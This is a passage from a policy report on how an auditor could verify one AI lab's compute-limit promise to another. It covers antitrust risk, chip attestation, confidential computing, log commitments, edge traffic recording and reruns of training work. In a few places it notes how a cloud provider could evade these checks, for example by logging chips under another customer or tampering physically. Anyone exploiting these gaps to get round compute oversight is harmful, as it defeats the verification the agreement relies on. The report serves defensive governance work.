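The method does not hide B's total from A. To hide it, the providers would have to compare the sum with the limit inside the calculation and publish only whether the sum was below the limit. Cryptographic methods known as secure multiparty computation can do this, and three small numbers would be an easy case.

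Private addition also cannot detect a false input. If provider 3 enters 1 instead of 4, the published sum is 9, which puts B under the limit, even though every step of the calculation is correct. An auditor at each provider therefore has to check the total before it is split and confirm that the provider entered that total. The auditors should also collect the three column sums before anyone publishes, because otherwise the last provider to publish could choose a number that gave the answer it wanted. If the providers all trusted one auditor, that firm could add the totals itself, so the cryptography is worth using only when they don't want any single firm to see all three.

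### Antitrust law

Even if B consents, antitrust law might still bar the labs from exchanging this information. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

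The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. If the court decided that the agreement had no other purpose, even a compelling safety argument would be unlikely to save it. A court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each lab setting its own timetable, very differently. A and B's promise carries a high legal risk because it caps the size of each lab's training runs.

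A compute statement could make their position worse. Cartels tend to break down when members cannot tell who is cheating, so they often have a system for checking each member's output. The auditor may be at risk too. In 2015 the European Court of Justice upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that sold no chemicals itself but organised meetings and supplied sales data for cartels of chemical producers.

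Recent American cases also suggest that passing data through an intermediary is not enough protection. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared software. The court relied on allegations that the hotels had exchanged current, nonpublic data on prices and occupancy, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels in 2025. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) attributes the different outcomes to whether the software pooled competitors' nonpublic information. In a third dispute, food companies have sued sugar producers and an outside market analyst, alleging that the producers exchanged price and supply data through the analyst, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026). These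 are still allegations. They also concern prices, which a compute statement would not include, though a lab's compute use is roughly equivalent to a hotel's occupancy.

The labs' best American precedent is a 2014 policy statement in which the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical details such as attack signatures. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* contrasts these with information on prices, output, costs and strategic plans, and treats training investment and release timing as closer to competitively sensitive information. One lab's compute total would give a rival evidence about both its training investment and its release timing.

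Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini have already sued over the calls for a slowdown. On 18 September, they filed a proposed class action against the four companies that sell these products, alleging an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The complaint relies largely on public statements from 12 September. A signed contract with quarterly compute statements would be much stronger evidence of an agreement.

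The subscribers may still struggle to prove they lost anything. Legal 500 reports that a judge dismissed claims that Google's default-search deals had held back innovation, because the plaintiffs had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. People who say they would have had a better chatbot could face the same problem.

### Exemption or guidance

Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies need not wait for a waiver before beginning. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

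FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Stanley Woodward, who is temporarily running the DOJ's Antitrust Division, was more open and offered a meeting to any lab with a concrete concern. The DOJ was also reportedly considering new guidance.

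Most of the antitrust experts featured in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision. If that expert is right, the rule of reason would not help A and B much, because the benefit they claim is safety.

By early December there was no public sign of official guidance on the question. The agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. Eleven states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries and singled out information sharing as a concern, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

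The usual precautions for sharing data among competitors fit a compute statement poorly. Until 2023, for example, a safe harbour in the agencies' health care guidelines generally allowed competitors to exchange price and cost data if a third party collected it, it was more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed. No provider could account for more than a quarter of any figure, and readers had to be unable to tell which provider any of the data came from. An independent auditor would satisfy the first condition, but meeting the others would defeat the statement's purpose, because A wants recent information about one named company.

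The labs could reduce the risk by separating how accurately a hyperscaler measures compute from what it found about B. More than 50 chemical companies already share audits of their suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*. Labs could similarly share an audit of the hyperscaler's measurements that doesn't mention any customer. Only the finding about B would then pass between rivals, and "below 10^26" is safer to share than the exact total because A could make less use of it in its own planning, though none of this would excuse the limit itself.

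Before signing, A and B could ask the DOJ for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. They would have to describe the limit, the wording of the finding and the people who would receive it. A favourable letter would be persuasive in court, but it would not stop the states or private plaintiffs from suing. It also would not bind European regulators, who can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. If Congress set the limit, the labs would no longer have to agree on one, and the compute statement would be evidence that B was obeying the law.

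## Could chips and outside sensors supply evidence that the provider cannot alter?

Most of the evidence behind the compute statement comes from the hyperscaler's own logs, counters and meters. Some chips can sign reports about themselves, and outside devices could record what enters and leaves a data centre. If the hyperscaler cannot easily alter this evidence, the auditor needs to trust the hyperscaler less.

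A hardware attestation is a message, signed by a chip, that reports which software and settings the chip is running. Accountants use the same word for work that ends in a signed opinion, such as a SOC 2 report. The chip's message contains no opinion on whether lab B kept its promise, so somebody still has to decide what it means for lab A.

### What one signed report proves

Suppose the auditor wants to check one of B's Nvidia H100s. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out the steps. The auditor sends the machine a nonce, a random number that has not been used before. A processor inside the GPU then measures the driver and the start-up software by calculating a hash of each. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash completely. The GPU signs these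 measurements, along with the nonce, using a secret key built into it at the factory.

The auditor checks the signature and confirms that Nvidia certified the key and has not withdrawn the certificate. A matching nonce shows that the report is fresh, because an old report would contain an old number. The auditor then compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for approved software. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the results, including the driver and start-up software versions and whether the nonce and measurements match.

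If everything matches, the auditor knows that a genuine Nvidia chip was running approved software at that moment. This is a much better test of identity than a serial-number sticker. The non-working replica servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme could carry a real server's labels, but they could not produce a signature.

The report does not count operations or name the customer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on similar technology in AMD's processors, notes that attestation proves which code somebody loaded but not that the code is correct. If the hyperscaler's metering program uses the wrong peak speed, the program gives the wrong answer even if the chip signs an accurate report about it.

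Suppose the auditor sends a nonce every hour to each of B's 20,000 declared accelerators. After 100 days, the auditor has 48 million valid reports, one for every accelerator-hour in the statement. These are good evidence that the declared chips exist, but they don't cover the 10,000 accelerators that the hyperscaler logged under company C's name, because the auditor never sent those chips a nonce as part of B's fleet. They also don't cover chips in a building the auditor doesn't know about.

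*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that attestation also does not show where a chip is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a possible remedy, in which a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond must come from a chip at most 150 kilometres away. One study that Ansari cites estimates that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. An auditor could use the network to confirm, without visiting every site, that declared chips are roughly where the provider says they are.

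Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious system that does not rely on the auditor to send each request. Secure boot would let each chip run only approved system software, which would make the chip sign a certificate for every job stating which code and data the job used. If nobody could switch this off unnoticed, the hyperscaler could not omit a job run on those chips. Engineers have so far built only a limited version, and the auditor would still need to know which chips exist.

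### Checking private records inside a protected machine

Chips that can sign such reports usually also support confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it. The hardware isolates and encrypts part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment, so that the cloud provider's software cannot read or change its contents. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia extends this protection from the main processor to the GPUs and the links between them. A customer can check signed reports from both kinds of chip before sending any data.

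A compute statement could use this to protect B's secrets. The labs would agree on a short program that reads B's logs, calculates the total and outputs only whether it is below 10^26 FLOP. A's engineers could study the program in advance, and the hardware's report would confirm that that exact program had produced the answer. A would learn that the arithmetic was right without sending a clean team to read the logs. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted something similar with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, running safety tests on a model confidentially. The auditor would still have to test the inputs, as with private addition across several providers.

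B's training run itself is harder to check this way because of its size. In April 2026, Ansari called scale the central limitation and wrote that current GPUs did not support confidential computing across several chips. Newer hardware has partly removed this limitation. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a server with Nvidia's Blackwell B300 chips can give a customer a protected group of one, two, four or eight GPUs. B's 20,000 accelerators would make 2,500 groups of eight, and the auditor would need a way to link the reports from all the groups to one run. The hyperscaler's software still manages the network that connects the GPUs inside each server.

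B might also object to the slowdown. On Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper, confidential mode barely slowed work that was mostly calculation, but it slowed work that moved a lot of data in and out of the GPU.

### Who vouches for the chip

An attestation moves trust from the hyperscaler to whoever certifies the chip, which for an H100 is Nvidia. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* shows that the company supplies the reference values, runs the main service that checks reports against them, and runs the service that lists revoked certificates. A separate verifier does not necessarily reduce this dependence. Intel's service checks reports from Intel processors but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and it issues no combined result if Nvidia's service is unavailable.

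Users also have to trust the firmware, the low-level software built into the chip. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Manufacturers can sometimes fix firmware with an update, but they usually cannot fix a flaw in the circuits once the chip is made. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, though they allow that these features might be secure enough.

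A would find it hardest to trust the provider's physical control of the machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the usual security model distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the software but trusts it as the physical host of the machine. Researchers have recently shown that people with physical access can attack such chips in practice. An ordinary customer who fears a rogue administrator may reasonably accept this risk, but in A's case the company with physical access is also the one whose statement the auditor is checking.

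Seals, cameras and surprise inspections could reduce the risk by making tampering likely to leave traces. Ansari argues that this should be the aim, as it is for nuclear inspectors, because nobody can make a chip completely tamper-proof. The auditor would then have to inspect the seals, which would require some of the site visits that attestation was supposed to avoid.

A hyperscaler that designs its own accelerators may have no outside chip maker to vouch for them. Google's servers contain a security chip called Titan. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes how a Google device signs each Titan's identity during manufacture and how Google stores the result in its own registry. Google has also built attestation into its TPU servers for Private AI Compute, a service that handles personal data from users' devices. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), this attestation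 uses keys bound to Titan at the factory, and Google compares each attestation report with reference values that it keeps internally.

In November 2025, Google said that an external auditor had validated the service's design and that Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) describes Caliptra, an open-source component inside the chip package that can sign measurements of TPUs. Outsiders can study Caliptra's design, but they cannot learn from it whether a particular chip follows that design or who controls the keys.

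Amazon's arrangement is similar. Its cloud business, AWS, signs reports about its virtual machines through its own certificate authority, according to AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*. For the isolated environments it calls enclaves, AWS names its own Nitro Hypervisor, the software that separates customers' virtual machines, as the root of trust. As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that Amazon's Trainium accelerators sign their own reports.

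Amazon has had outsiders review parts of this system. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, says that the security firm NCC Group affirmed all of Nitro's security claims in 2023. Wilson also describes 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that a newer component keeps customers' virtual machines apart. The review and the proof are strong evidence that one customer cannot read another's data, but they provide no evidence about whether Amazon would certify a false report.

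A hyperscaler that vouches for its own chips still gives A some protection. Google registers each signing device's key in an in-person ceremony, and the device keeps the private key only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. A single dishonest employee would therefore find it hard to invent a chip's identity. But A has much less protection against Google's management, which can change the procedure.

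Evidence would be harder for a provider to forge if several companies signed it. According to Google Cloud, Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple's users, relies on Google's Titan chips, Intel's processors and Nvidia's GPUs when it runs in Google's data centres. Google could not easily forge the parts that Intel and Nvidia certify. However, Apple is the customer and decides what to send to those machines, whereas A would be reading reports from machines that B rents, and would see them only if B and the hyperscaler agreed to pass them on.

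### Making later changes visible

A hyperscaler doesn't need special chips to show that nobody has rewritten its logs. At midnight each day, it could send the auditor a hash of that day's allocation log and counter readings, which is called a log commitment. After the quarter ends, the auditor recalculates the hashes from the stored logs, and any mismatch shows that somebody has changed a file. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes regardless of file size, so a hundred daily hashes would take up about three kilobytes, even though they cover 173 billion readings of each counter.

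Google already publishes hashes of programs before running them on its Private AI Compute servers, so it cannot later substitute a different program and claim that it was the original.

Daily commitments would stop the hyperscaler from adjusting the logs at the end of the quarter, after seeing that B's total was 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, to bring it below the limit. To produce a false total, it would have to plan from the start and keep every day's entries consistent. But if the hyperscaler records B's machines under company C's name on 14 May, that day's hash preserves the false name, so the auditor still has to compare the entry with contracts, payments and other outside evidence.

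Commitments would also make a back-check by a second audit firm more useful. The second firm would know it was reading the same logs the hyperscaler had committed to months earlier. If a file had disappeared, the hash would not restore it, but the hyperscaler could not deny that it had existed.

If each hash covered only B's total for the day, A could discover that total by hashing every plausible value until one matched. The hyperscaler can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and revealing the number only to the auditor.

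### Recording traffic at the data centre's edge

Another approach is to place a device between an AI cluster and the outside world, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes. The device would hash all the data going in and out and send only the hashes to a verifier. The operator would store the data.

The verifier would later choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a separate secure cluster. That cluster would rerun the declared work and check whether it produced the recorded output. The verifier would learn whether the records matched but would never see B's data.

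The verifier can check a random sample instead of every record. If 0.1% of the records are false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them, by the same calculation as for the 25 access approvals. This holds whether the data centre produced a million records or a trillion. A computer can draw a far bigger sample than an accountant reading forms can.

The design is unusual because it contains no processor that both sides must trust. A verifier would suspect a recording device that the hyperscaler built, and the hyperscaler would suspect the verifier's device of copying its secrets. It is also difficult to certify one chip for both sides. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 review which concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

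In this design, each side therefore supplies some of the equipment and observes the other's. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the hyperscaler a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the hyperscaler can confirm that only hashes leave. The verifier uses another splitter to check that the hyperscaler has not altered the hashes.

The device also needs random numbers, for example to overwrite parts of each data packet where somebody could hide a message. If one side chose these numbers, the other might suspect that they also contained a message. Each side therefore commits to its own number before either side reveals one, and the device combines the two.

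The design assumes that someone monitors the building, that all data leaves through the recorded cables, and that the operator stores everything the device hashes for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues focus on data centres that serve finished models to outside customers. A hyperscaler's cables may also carry data belonging to hospitals and banks that never agreed to recording, so B would probably need its own section of the network.

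Even if these assumptions hold, the auditor would still need other evidence of how B used its chips. The labs' limit applies to the work itself, but Cankaya and colleagues say the device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving and does not directly prevent the work.

They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a much smaller amount for materials. Nobody has yet tested the full design on real hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They note that other engineers have built similar traffic-cleaning devices that run at full speed. They want specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to try to defeat the design before anyone relies on it.

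### Rerunning declared work

Repeating B's whole training run to check it would cost as much as the original, but an auditor could repeat short pieces of it if B regularly saved copies of the model and recorded which data it used between them. The auditor would choose a saved copy at random, run the next steps on the same data, and see whether the result matched B's next copy.

Repeating a thousandth of B's quarter would take 48,000 accelerator-hours, or four days on 500 accelerators, and would cost $96,000 at $2 an hour. If the pieces matched, the auditor would have good evidence that B did the training it declared and that the training used about as much compute as B said. The auditor would not learn whether B also did something else.

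A rerun may differ slightly from the original even if B is honest. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result can depend on the order in which they add them. The auditor must either tolerate small differences or reproduce the original conditions exactly. Cankaya and colleagues report that many fast systems for running trained models already give identical results when the hardware, software and batch size are the same. They add that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in 2026 that gives repeatable results in a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed.

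The auditor also needs somewhere to do the reruns. B will not want to send its data and half-trained models to A, and A will not trust a rerun on the hyperscaler's machines. Baker and colleagues list small clusters that both sides can secure as one of the things that still have to be built.

Reruns would also strengthen evidence from electricity meters. Power readings alone put only a loose upper limit on hidden computation, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), but that limit becomes much tighter when the verifier can rerun the declared work.

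### What an auditor could use now

Ansari rates 20 techniques as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. The techniques most useful for checking an international agreement are the least mature. Billing records, rough power monitoring and physical inspections are currently deployable. The techniques that require research and development include metering on the chip, proving how a developer trained a model, and using trusted execution environments to verify AI work at the standard a regulator would need.

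Metering on the chip would help A most, because it would directly measure the quantity in the compute statement. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari describes a proposed tamper-resistant circuit that would track computation. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. But nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. If work began in January 2027, the earliest an auditor could rely on these meters would be between mid-2032 and early 2035.

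The table sorts the techniques by what they could do for the auditor of a compute statement. The ratings partly follow Ansari's, but Ansari's list of 20 techniques does not include log commitments or recording at the edge.

| Technique | Readiness | Auditor's work it could replace | Auditor's work it would only support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed reports of a chip's identity and software | Usable now on chips that support them | Checking labels and software versions on declared chips | Checking who used the chips and for how long |
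| Log commitments | Usable now | Looking for later changes to the logs | Testing whether entries were true when written |
| Power meters | Usable now for rough checks | None | Checking utilisation and idle machines |
| Private calculation in a trusted execution environment | Needs development | Having people read B's logs to recalculate the total | Testing the logs themselves |
| Signed certificates for every job | Needs development | Classifying jobs on known chips | Searching for unknown chips |
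| Rerunning declared work | Needs development | Relying on B's account of its declared jobs | Checking that the total is complete |
| Tamper-resistant meters on the chip | Unproven | Sampling utilisation | Searching for unknown chips |
| Recording traffic at the edge | Unproven | Relying on the operator's record of what crossed the cables | Looking for undeclared work in a known building |

None of these techniques would replace the search for data centres missing from the hyperscaler's list, because the auditor has to find a building before anyone can install a sensor in it. Most plans for international agreements also still rely on people. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include checks built into chips, four include outside devices, and three include rerunning declared work.

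Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic that a combination of inspectors, cameras, sensors, chip features and reruns would prevent violations at sites that inspectors already monitor. One reason is that the authorities could shut down the whole site if doubts remained. An accounting firm working for two labs could not shut down a hyperscaler's data centre, so it would have to report any remaining doubts to A.

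The labs could test the less mature techniques before an agreement depends on them. Cankaya and colleagues say a useful demonstration of recording at the edge needs only one server running a model, one recording device and one server to check the results. A and B could each hire a team to try to fool the equipment, and pay a bonus to the team that succeeds.
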